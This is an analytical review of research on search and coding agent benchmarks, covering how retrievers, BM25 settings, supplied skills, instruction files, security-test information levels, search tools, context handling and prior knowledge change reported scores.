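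The 58-point gap between GPT-4.1's oracle score and its 35.42% with embeddings doesn't isolate the effect of an imperfect retriever, because the oracle condition changes much more than the ranking of documents. Chen and colleagues come close to attributing the whole gap to the retriever when they write that agents could reach "substantially high accuracy" if it were perfect. In the oracle condition, the model gets full texts instead of excerpts, with no distractors among them. It has the evidence for every clue at once, whereas a searching agent often needs to solve one clue before it knows what to look for next. It also doesn't have to decide when to stop searching. Evaluators could test some of these differences separately, for instance by mixing the evidence with hard negatives or cutting it to 512 tokens.

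Part of the gap is due to the model. Qwen3-32B scored 73 points higher in the oracle condition than with the embedding retriever, but it searched less than once per question on average, even though the prompt told it to use the tool. For some questions it therefore sent no query, so no retriever could have returned the evidence. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the low scores of open models mainly to their difficulty in alternating between reasoning and search.

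The oracle score isn't a strict upper limit on an agent's score either. An agent with search may remember an answer that it would have misread in the evidence, or find a clearer page that nobody marked as evidence. It can also read long evidence in pieces, which could help with the 50 questions whose evidence was too long for Qwen3-32B.

### Whether more searching can replace a better retriever

More reasoning effort makes gpt-oss-20B search longer and score higher. Chen and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of both gpt-oss models with both retrievers, so their results also show whether searching longer makes up for poor retrieval.

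| Model and effort | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, low | 4.11% | 13.37% | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium | 16.39% | 29.88% | 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high | 21.08% | 34.58% | 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low | 9.52% | 24.94% | 15.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 23.73% | 37.59% | 13.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 28.67% | 42.89% | 14.2 |

Higher effort only partly makes up for a weaker retriever. The smaller model scored higher with BM25 at medium effort than with embeddings at low effort, but it made about 14 searches per question instead of 2. With BM25 at high effort, it still scored 9 points lower than with embeddings at medium effort, despite making 27 searches instead of 14. The advantage of embeddings over BM25 hardly changed between medium and high effort, so within that range the effects of retriever and effort roughly add up.

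### How settings and passages change the result

These comparisons all used BM25 with k1 at 0.9 and b at 0.4. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested whether these settings caused BM25's low scores by running gpt-oss-20B at high effort on the same 830 questions.

The first run repeated the original experiment with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and scored 42.1%, compared with 34.6% originally. It used a newer version of vLLM, the software that runs the model, and another team using a recent version had obtained 42.2%. If the software caused the 7.5-point difference, its effect was half as large as that of changing the retriever for GPT-5. The results below are therefore comparable only with each other and with the 42.1%.

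| What BM25 searched | k1 | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 0.9 | 0.4 | 25.9% |
| Full documents | 3.8 | 0.87 | 44.3% |
| Full documents | 10 | 1 | 50.6% |
| First 512 tokens of each document | 0.9 | 0.4 | 51.3% |
| Passages of up to 250 words | 0.9 | 0.4 | 57.2% |
| Passages, with the top 50 re-ranked | 0.9 | 0.4 | 68.9% |

BM25's main problem was document length. A long document has more chances to repeat the words of a query, and a low b corrects for this only weakly, so long pages can rank above short ones that have the right facts. Raising b, or searching only the start of each document, fixes much of the problem. Meng and colleagues warn that they chose the values 10 and 1 by trying many combinations on the benchmark's own questions, so the 50.6% is probably too favourable. The values 3.8 and 0.87 are a fairer test because they come from work on a different dataset.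 With them, BM25 scored 2 points more than the embedding retriever, a difference that could be chance. A large part of the advantage that Chen and colleagues found for embeddings may therefore reflect BM25's settings, though this has not been tested for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

Meng and colleagues also divided the documents into 2.8 million passages, which helped BM25 most. This is partly because the agent can see the part of a document that matched, even if it comes after the first 512 tokens, and partly because passages take up less of the model's context. When gpt-oss-20B searched full documents with BM25, it left about a fifth of the questions unanswered because it reached a limit on its context or output, and these counted as wrong. With passages, this happened for about 3%.

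For some retrievers, the agent scores higher with passages than with documents only because it finishes more runs. With SPLADE-v3, a retriever that learns how much weight to give each word, its score rose from 47.6% with documents to 51.6% with passages, even though accuracy among finished runs fell from about 58% to 53%. That fall doesn't show that documents are better, because the runs that failed to finish with documents were probably the harder ones. Limits had an even larger effect on GPT-5.2, which Meng and colleagues tested once with embeddings. It scored 45.1% because 354 of its 830 runs reached a limit of 100 steps. It answered about 79% of the other questions correctly.

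The last row of the table adds re-ranking, in which a second model rescores and reorders the retriever's top results. A re-ranker processes the query and a passage together, which is more accurate than comparing stored numbers but too slow for a whole corpus. With monoT5-3B, a small re-ranker, gpt-oss-20B found 71.6% of the evidence instead of 61.6% and needed about three fewer searches. From the first row to the last, the score rose 43 points with the same model weights and the same documents.

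How well a retriever works also depends partly on how the agent writes queries. For one question about a football match, gpt-oss-20B searched for "90+7" in quotation marks, followed by attendance and 61700. BM25 can match such terms exactly, while developers usually train other retrievers on full questions in ordinary language. Meng and colleagues had a second copy of gpt-oss-20B rewrite each query as a natural question, based on the agent's latest reasoning. Accuracy on passages rose from 41.7% to 45.9% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B but fell from 57.2% to 55.7% with BM25.

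### Scientific papers, where BM25 does much better

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an even larger advantage for BM25 in *SAGE*, which tests searches for scientific papers. They replaced the web search of DR Tulu, an open-source research agent, with one of three retrievers. Their benchmark has 600 short-form questions, each with one paper as its answer, and 600 open-ended requests for relevant literature. The corpus covers four fields, with about 40,000 to 50,000 papers in each.

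| Retriever, five results per search | Short-form questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8% | 25.5% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 46.9% | 26.0% |
| ReasonIR | 38.7% | 17.3% |

The short-form column shows the share of questions for which the right paper appears anywhere in the agent's answer or citations. The open-ended column shows a weighted recall that gives the most relevant papers double credit. An agent can raise its short-form score by listing more papers, and DR Tulu listed more with BM25 (22 on average) than with the embedding retrievers (14 and 17). But list length can't explain all of BM25's lead, because with ReasonIR and ten results per search, the agent listed 36 papers and scored only 49.3%.

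Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores with embedding retrievers mainly to a mismatch between those retrievers and the agent's queries. DR Tulu tends to string keywords together, which suits BM25. In one example, ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in their titles, and the agent's next queries emphasized that phrase even more. But query style is at most part of the explanation, because Hu and colleagues found that Search-R1, which writes queries in natural language, also did far better with BM25 (35.0%, against 17.5% and 12.9% with the embedding retrievers).

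The questions may also favour exact matching. Each short-form question names a paper related to the target and some of the works that both cite, so the target's reference list will contain those works' titles word for word. When Hu and colleagues removed this information, DR Tulu's score with BM25 fell by about 25%, more than when they removed any other kind of clue.

They attribute the opposite ranking on BrowseComp-Plus to its documents, which are half as long on average and often give the answer near the beginning. On that benchmark, Qwen3-Embedding-8B processed only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while BM25 searched all the text, including much that was irrelevant. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that BM25's score nearly doubled when it searched only the first 512 tokens.

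### Changing the documents

A different corpus can change a score even when the question and retriever stay the same. Hu and colleagues added each paper's authors, venue, year, citation count and eight keywords to the start of its text. DR Tulu's short-form score rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with BM25, but by less than 2 points with either embedding retriever.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size by adding educational web pages to BrowseComp-Plus, bringing it to 9,771,311 documents. The new corpus is about 98 times the size of the original, though they describe it as roughly ten times larger. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with the embedding retriever and rose from 3.49% to 5.42% with BM25. Chen and colleagues think BM25 improved because a larger corpus gives better estimates of how rare each word is.

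They conclude that the larger corpus leaves the ranking of retrievers and agents unchanged. That holds for the retrievers, but with BM25 the two agents they tested changed places. Search-R1 was ahead of Qwen3-32B on the original corpus (3.86% against 3.49%) and behind it on the larger one (4.72% against 5.42%), though both gaps are small enough to be chance. The embedding retriever's lead over BM25 also shrank, from 6.5 points to 3.6 for Search-R1 and from 6.9 to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B, and a 1.7-point lead is small enough to be chance. These two agents were the weakest in the study and search fewer than two times per question, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that searches much more, such as GPT-5, would perform with 98 times as many documents.

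Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, used GPT-5.4 to translate the evidence documents and left the questions and expected answers in English. In the multilingual version, the documents are spread at random over 12 languages, including English. In the cross-lingual version, all the evidence for a question is in the same language.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the four models Lu and colleagues tested, scored 64.70% on the original corpus with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Its score fell to 48.80% on the multilingual version and 42.29% on the cross-lingual one. With BM25, which can match little more than names and numbers across languages, its score fell from 45.06% to 18.55% and 17.47%. The model made more searches with the translated documents but found less of the evidence. Each figure comes from one run, but drops of about 16 points or more are far too large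 to be noise. The test may be harder than searching a fully foreign-language corpus, because Lu and colleagues describe translating only the evidence. If the hard negatives stayed in English, English queries would tend to retrieve them first.

Lu and colleagues also ran the other three models in the oracle condition, which shows how much of the difficulty remains when no search is necessary:

| Model | Search, original | Search, cross-lingual | Oracle, original | Oracle, cross-lingual |
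|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 32.89% | 11.93% | 90.36% | 77.59% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.07% | 15.18% | 94.70% | 85.28% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.55% | 17.95% | 93.86% | 89.16% |

With search, the three models each lost between 20 and 23 points. In the oracle condition, gpt-oss-20B lost 12.8 points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 4.7. The change of language therefore affects gpt-oss-20B's use of evidence more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's, a difference that a test with search alone would have missed. Translation errors may have caused some of the oracle losses, although experts who checked 200 documents in each language gave average ratings above 4 out of 5.

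Results for individual languages distinguish more clearly between trouble finding evidence and trouble reading it. On questions with evidence in Yoruba, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 7% with search and 94% in the oracle condition, so nearly all the difficulty was in finding the evidence. With Japanese evidence, it scored 4% and 74%, which suggests it had trouble both finding and reading the evidence. Each language had only about 70 questions, so small differences between languages mean little.

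More effort didn't make up for the effect of translating the corpus. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B made about 29 searches per question on the translated corpora and scored 15%, the same score it got on the original corpus at low effort with two searches per question. Adding the agent's current reasoning to each query raised its score by 2 to 3 points on every version of the corpus.

### Why newer scores are hard to compare

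Recent work on BrowseComp-Plus often aims to improve retrieval for existing models. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that searches long passages but returns only the most relevant snippet of each, so that less text builds up in the agent's context. The paper reports higher accuracy for this harness than for two other open-source ones with all three models tested, including GPT-5.4. The result also held on a corpus of 553 million documents, but that test has only 57 questions, so the standard error is up to 6.6 points.

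Comparing scores from different papers seldom isolates one cause. *Question's Gambit* (2026) lists earlier results from systems with an extra memory module, a system with a retriever trained on agents' queries, and one that could also open full documents. The graders differ too. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, and *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes an official protocol that uses Qwen3-32B. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* ranks retrievers separately from agents, but its agent ranking includes models paired with different retrievers. Comparing two models there requires filtering the results by retriever first.

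## How supplied documents, search tools and context handling change the score

Besides improving the retriever, an evaluator can supply documents with the task, so that the agent may not need to search for them. When the agent does search, the harness determines whether results go into a file or straight into the model's context (the text available to it when it chooses its next step), and how long old results stay in context. In a small study from 2024, supplying a short description of each target raised GPT-4's success rate from 7% to 87%. In other experiments, extra documents made no measurable difference or lowered the score.

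### Written skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts or templates. The harness shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model can open the full text if it seems useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as hydrology and finance. Each combination attempted every task three times with the relevant skills and three times without, and test scripts marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them.

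If a skill contained the answer, the test would measure copying. Li and colleagues therefore required skills to cover a whole class of problems, and rejected any that included file names, numbers or outputs specific to the task. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain is probably larger than on an unfiltered set. They did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length, and acknowledge that some of the gain could come from having more context.

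| Harness | Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| OpenHands | GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

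In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM 5.1 by 13 points without skills and trailed it by 4 with them. The 4-point deficit could be chance, but the 17-point swing is less likely to be. Opus 4.8's higher starting score doesn't explain its smaller gain, because skills closed only 15.5% of the gap between its score and a perfect one, compared with 38.1% for GLM 5.1. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in Claude Code and OpenHands, but with skills it scored 8 points higher in Claude Code.

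Gains from supplied skills were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points). Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data. Tasks supplied with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18.0 for those with one. These were different tasks, so the extra skills may not be the reason for the smaller gain.

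The evidence that skills lower performance on individual tasks is weak. The average pass rate was lower with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, but the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes out of 54 runs in each condition. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports a drop of 39.3 points on one task in an earlier edition of the benchmark.

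Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered scores more. Li and colleagues asked three agents to write skills and then solve the tasks with only those skills, and all three scored 8 to 12 points lower than they had with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened its skills, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong.

### Gains that hide losses

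An average gain can conceal tasks that an agent solved before and now fails. For the same N tasks run with and without skills,

change in pass rate = (gains − regressions) / N

where a gain is a task that the agent solves only with skills and a regression is one that it solves only without them. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted both on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. They tested three combinations of model and harness, each with three automatically written sets of skills. On the Treasury questions, one set gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten gains and two regressions, a rise of 8.5 points. Another gave it twelve gains but seven regressions, a rise of only 5.3 points.

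The 18 comparisons produced 553 gains and 324 regressions in total. Every comparison showed a net improvement, but only three remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All three involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where its score rose from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1%. Even these gains may not carry over to new tasks, because the skills were based on the agent's failures in an earlier run of the same benchmark.

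The 324 regressions overstate the harm done by skills. Tank and Nama ran each condition only once per task. If an agent solves a task half the time, two runs under the same condition will give different results half the time. Chance would therefore produce both gains and regressions even if the skills had no effect.

Tank and Nama looked for causes in the records of the 81 regressions on Treasury questions. In 59 of them, the agent consulted a skill and then used the wrong table, date or definition, although it had read the question correctly without skills. In another 14, the agent opened no skill. Tank and Nama attribute these to the skill descriptions, which stay in the prompt throughout a run. They looked for supporting evidence, such as the same task failing with several sets of skills. But all three sets were compared with the same baseline run, so one lucky pass in that run could make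 all three appear to cause a failure.

### Choosing from a large library

In most of this evidence, evaluators chose the right skills for each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) argues that real agents have to choose from whatever library is installed, and proposes a benchmark that compares performance with no skill, with a chosen skill and with automatic selection.

Experiments suggest that agents often overlook useful skills in larger libraries. *Skill-Use* (2026) placed one relevant skill among 9, 19 or 29 random ones. Performance fell mainly as the library grew from one skill to ten, especially for weaker models, and in most failures the agent opened no skill rather than the wrong one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern as libraries grew. Agents largely resumed loading the relevant skills when it hid the descriptions of irrelevant ones, so those descriptions seem to have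 caused the problem.

Researchers disagree about how large a skill library must be before agents perform worse. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which selection accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. According to the survey, the point at which accuracy declines depends on the length of the skill descriptions and how much the skills overlap. *SkillCoach* (2026) reports that distractors lowered most agents' scores, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill-selection score fell from 98 to 78.

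The effect on task success can also be large. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, describes a study that expanded small sets of helpful skills to a library of 202 and found that the pass rate fell by 21 points. The study had selected 38 task-model pairs on which skills had already raised the pass rate by at least 4 points, so part of the fall may be because chance had inflated the earlier pass rates.

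A harness could use a retriever to narrow the choice, but that brings back the retriever's weaknesses. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tested searches for stored household procedures, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. Embedding retrieval worked well with familiar objects but much worse when the new task named unfamiliar ones, even though the procedure was the same.

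### Instruction files for coding agents

Many developers add a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a code repository to tell agents about its layout, tools and conventions. These files have not had the measurable benefit that skills had in SkillsBench. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from repositories whose developers had already added such files.

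| Files compared with no file | Tasks | Average change in success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Written by a language model | New tasks | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Written by the developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect, so none of these changes can be distinguished from chance. The model-written files did increase costs, by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

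The agents followed the files closely. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Python, which is common in training data, and suggest that files might help more with rarer languages. The agents could also read the code, so they may have learned little from a general overview that they couldn't find out themselves.

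Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success, in 288 runs on at most 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. This is weak evidence that the files have no effect, because in Khatri's simulations a study of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect would require about 120 to 200 tasks.

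Adding tasks would help more than repeating the same ones, because agents solved most tasks either every time or never. Only the few tasks with mixed results could show a difference, and these varied between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent but not for the other. An evaluator who chooses tasks of suitable difficulty for one agent may therefore miss an effect on another.

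A file can also change how an agent works without changing its success rate. In one repository, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With this warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite less often, and its average time per task fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri found the difference after looking through the data, so the result needs repeating.

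Two agents tested "with an instruction file" may receive different instructions from the same repository, because harnesses handle these files differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, shows that some harnesses load instruction files in subfolders only when the agent opens something there. Another harness, Hermes, blocks a whole file if any of its text resembles an attempt to hijack the agent.

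### How much a security test reveals

Security researchers often vary the information they give agents, because finding an unknown flaw is a different ability from exploiting a known one. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested agents on 15 publicly known flaws. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The sample is small, but a difference of 12 flaws out of 15 is too large for chance to explain. The other models exploited none even with the descriptions, so the added information raised only GPT-4's score.

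Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, made this comparison on a much larger scale, with 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. To succeed, an agent has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the corrected one. The benchmark has four levels:

- Level 0 gives the agent only the faulty code.
- Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed.
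- Level 3 adds the developers' correction.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did better still at levels 2 and 3. These scores show how much the description helped a fixed model, but they are no guide to what current models can do. Part of the gap between levels 0 and 1 comes from the grading. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw but gets credit only for the listed one, so it could find a different, genuine flaw and still fail.

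Prior knowledge could also affect the comparison. Of the 142 flaws disclosed after its training data ended, GPT-4.1 succeeded on five at level 0 and eight at level 1. These numbers are too small to show whether the description helps less when the model can't have seen the flaw before.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 because it considers that level the most realistic, and says that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues argue that level 3 is realistic too, since attackers can study a published patch before everyone has installed it. Both can be right, because the levels represent different situations. Researchers can also use levels to separate skills, much as an oracle condition separates search from reading. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tells agents which web addresses are vulnerable at one of its levels,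 to test how well they exploit a flaw when they don't have to find it first.

### The search tool and the form of its results

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) varied the search tool, the harness and the way results reach the model. It used 116 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether an agent can find facts in a long history of conversations. Agents searched either with grep, which finds text matching an exact pattern, or with vector search (embedding retrieval) followed by re-ranking. Results went either directly into the model's context ("inline") or into a file that the agent then had to open or search.

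| Model | Harness | Grep, inline | Grep, file | Vector, inline | Vector, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 93.1% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 76.7% | 68.1% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chronos | 83.6% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 55.2% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 89.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% | 75.0% |
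| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 93.1% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 91.4% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 81.9% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chronos | 86.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 87.1% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 74.1% |

With inline results, grep beat vector search in all ten rows, though by only two questions for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. With files, vector search won in five rows and grep in the other five.

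Moving results to a file never raised a grep score, but it raised half of the vector scores. Vector search may return a lot of loosely related text, which a file keeps out of the context until the agent selects what it needs. Grep results are often short, so a file mainly adds a step that can go wrong. With the same search tool and conversations, GPT-5.4 in Codex answered 44 fewer questions correctly when its grep results went to a file. Sen and colleagues think agents sometimes fail to open the file, read it and search again when necessary, but they did not trace what caused individual failures.

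The harness also made a large difference. With inline grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos, a harness from the same research group, and 76.7% in Claude Code. Even in the grep condition, Chronos gives the model 15 vector-search results before its first search. It also adjusts its instructions to the type of question. The 93.1% is therefore not a score for grep alone, and the 16-point gap can't be attributed to any one feature of Chronos.

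A second experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on these results. Sen and colleagues varied the number of conversations from five to the full history of 39 to 66. The full-history setting should match the first experiment's inline condition, but Claude Opus 4.6 with grep now scored 94.0% in Claude Code and 89.7% in Chronos, which reverses the order of the harnesses. Vector search also beat grep in five of the nine combinations reported. Sen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The scores still vary enough to show that these agents are sensitive to their setup, but the ranking of grep and vector search is much less certain than the first table suggests.

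### Why exact matching can win in one test and lose in another

Grep's success with inline results may seem surprising, because embedding retrieval beat BM25 by a wide margin in the original BrowseComp-Plus experiments. Grep and BM25 both match words, but grep is cruder. In this study it ranked results by the number of matches, without giving more weight to rare words or correcting for length.

These weaknesses matter less in a small collection. If a word appears in 1% of documents, a search for it returns about 1,000 documents from a corpus of 100,000, but usually none or one from a history of 50 conversations. The agent can read all the matches and try another pattern if none helps. However, in the second experiment, vector search in Chronos scored higher than grep for four of the five models and tied for the other when the history had only five conversations, the fewest tested. The 15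 vector results supplied at the start may already cover much of such a small collection, which would make the later choice of tool less important.

Wording is another likely reason. LongMemEval questions are about dates, counts and preferences that often appear word for word in the conversations. Data preparation also extracted dates and events into separate text records, which made them easier to match. BrowseComp questions describe their targets indirectly, so a keyword search for "assistant professor in West Bengal" may miss a page that gives only the name of a university in Kolkata. An embedding retriever may connect the two.

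The length of each searchable item also matters. Sen and colleagues' tools searched individual turns of conversation, while the original BrowseComp-Plus experiments ranked whole web pages. When Meng and colleagues divided those pages into passages, BM25 did better than the same embedding retriever. The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, and neither shows that one kind of retriever is generally better.

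### Keeping a long search within the context

Every search adds text to the model's context, which has a fixed maximum size. In the standard BrowseComp-Plus setup, each search returns five excerpts of 512 tokens, or 2,560 tokens in total, so fifty searches would fill a 128,000-token context even without the model's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues saw agents on CyberGym fill their context by printing very large files. Performance can also decline before the context is full, as useful passages become harder to pick out from old results, a problem that Sen and colleagues call "context rot".

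A harness can free space in the context window by summarising old results, deleting them or starting again with only the question and some notes. A summary preserves the main findings but may omit a detail that turns out to matter. Deletion leaves recent results intact, but the agent may repeat searches whose results were deleted. A restart frees the most space and may help the agent abandon a mistaken idea, but it loses everything that isn't in the notes.

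The possible benefit depends on how many runs reach the limit. Suppose that a share q of runs finish without help and have accuracy a. The other runs would normally fail, but the harness lets them continue, and they then have accuracy r. The score is

S = q × a + (1 − q) × r

and the gain from context handling is (1 − q) × r. In one of Meng and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus experiments, with the SPLADE-v3 retriever and full documents, gpt-oss-20B scored 47.6% overall and about 58% on the runs that it finished. About 18% of its runs must therefore have failed to finish. Rescuing them could add at most 18 points, and would add about 5 if they were correct half as often as the others. When the same model searched passages with BM25, only about 3% of runs failed to finish, so the most it could gain was 3 points. A harness that clears old results earlier could also change a, which this estimate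 leaves out.

Other limits can hide the benefit of clearing the context. In the same study, clearing it would not have helped the GPT-5.2 runs that stopped at the step limit unless the evaluator also raised that limit.

Evaluators often change context handling and something else at the same time. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study of instruction files, the Qwen Code agent compressed its conversation at 60% of the maximum and cut command output to 2,000 tokens, while Claude Code and Codex used their default settings. These differences affect comparisons between agents, but not comparisons of one agent with and without an instruction file.

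Context handling also gives an agent more chances to search, so a higher score may come from more searching rather than better use of earlier results. An evaluator could check this by running the agent without context handling on the same total number of tokens, split across several independent attempts, with a fixed rule for choosing the final answer. If it then scored as well, the larger token budget would explain the benefit.

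## Whether agents find answers or confirm what they already know

A search agent can reach a correct answer by following clues to a page with information it didn't have. It can also start with a guess, search for it and stop when a page confirms it. For example, one BrowseComp question is about a paper on cultural traditions, science and cooking. A model that can recall the paper from training may need one search to confirm the title, while a model that has never seen it may need dozens to find it. Both get the same credit because the benchmark grades only the final answer.

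Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LiveBrowseComp* that much of agents' success on search benchmarks comes from this kind of confirmation. They call the pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning that an agent guesses from what it learned in training and uses search mainly to support its guesses. They ran three diagnostic tests on existing benchmarks, then built a new benchmark on facts too recent and obscure for the models to know.

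### Answers without any search

In the closed-book test, six models answered questions without tools from four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Pass@4, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts, ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 model-benchmark pairs and averaged 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly.

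Pass@4 can make a model's memory look more dependable than it is. A model with a 13.7% chance of success on every attempt would also reach 44.5% in four tries. The closed-book prompt also encouraged guessing by instructing models to commit to a candidate that fits most clues and to make their "best educated guess" when unsure. A model that can narrow the answer to a few plausible names may pass by trying a different one each time.

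Comparisons between models are also uncertain because the closed-book procedure varied. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro answer without reasoning first but let the GLM and Kimi models reason at length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 20.4% on BrowseComp may therefore understate how much it can answer without search.

### What the gain from search measures

The search gain is the score with tools minus the closed-book score. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored similarly with tools (73.0% and 69.8% on pass@4), but search appears to have contributed far more to DeepSeek's result, with a gain of 49.4 points compared with 28.5 for MiniMax.

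The gain depends on how much a model knew beforehand. Let k be the share of questions that it can answer closed-book, r the share of those that it still answers correctly with tools, and f its success rate with tools on all the other questions. Then

score with tools = k × r + (1 − k) × f

search gain = (1 − k) × f − k × (1 − r)

A model that already knows 44.5% of the answers can gain at most 55.5 points from search. If both models still gave every answer they knew when they searched (r = 1), MiniMax M2.5 would have found 51% of the answers it didn't know (f), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have found 62%. That is a difference of 11 points, compared with 21 points in search gain. If each model got a tenth of its known answers wrong when it searched, f would be 59% for MiniMax M2.5 and 65% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

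Scores on *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around facts from 2026, show the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without, while GLM-5 scored 39.2% and 1.1%. GLM-5 gained slightly more from search (38.1 points against 37.2), although Opus 4.8 answered more questions correctly.

Even f depends on more than search skill, since it also rises with a better retriever or a higher step limit. Background knowledge also helps a model search for things it doesn't know, for example when it can list the universities in West Bengal and check their staff pages. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro was free to reason in the runs with tools, part of its 49-point gain came from reasoning rather than search.

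### Taking the evidence away

For the second diagnostic, Fan and colleagues removed every evidence and gold document from the BrowseComp-Plus search index. The agents could search as usual, but no result would support the right answer.

| Model | Closed-book | Evidence blocked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 23.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 13.9 |
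| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 15.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 13.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 16.9 |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 19.9 |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no search tool. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents use search to confirm their guesses, and that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when it found no support for it.

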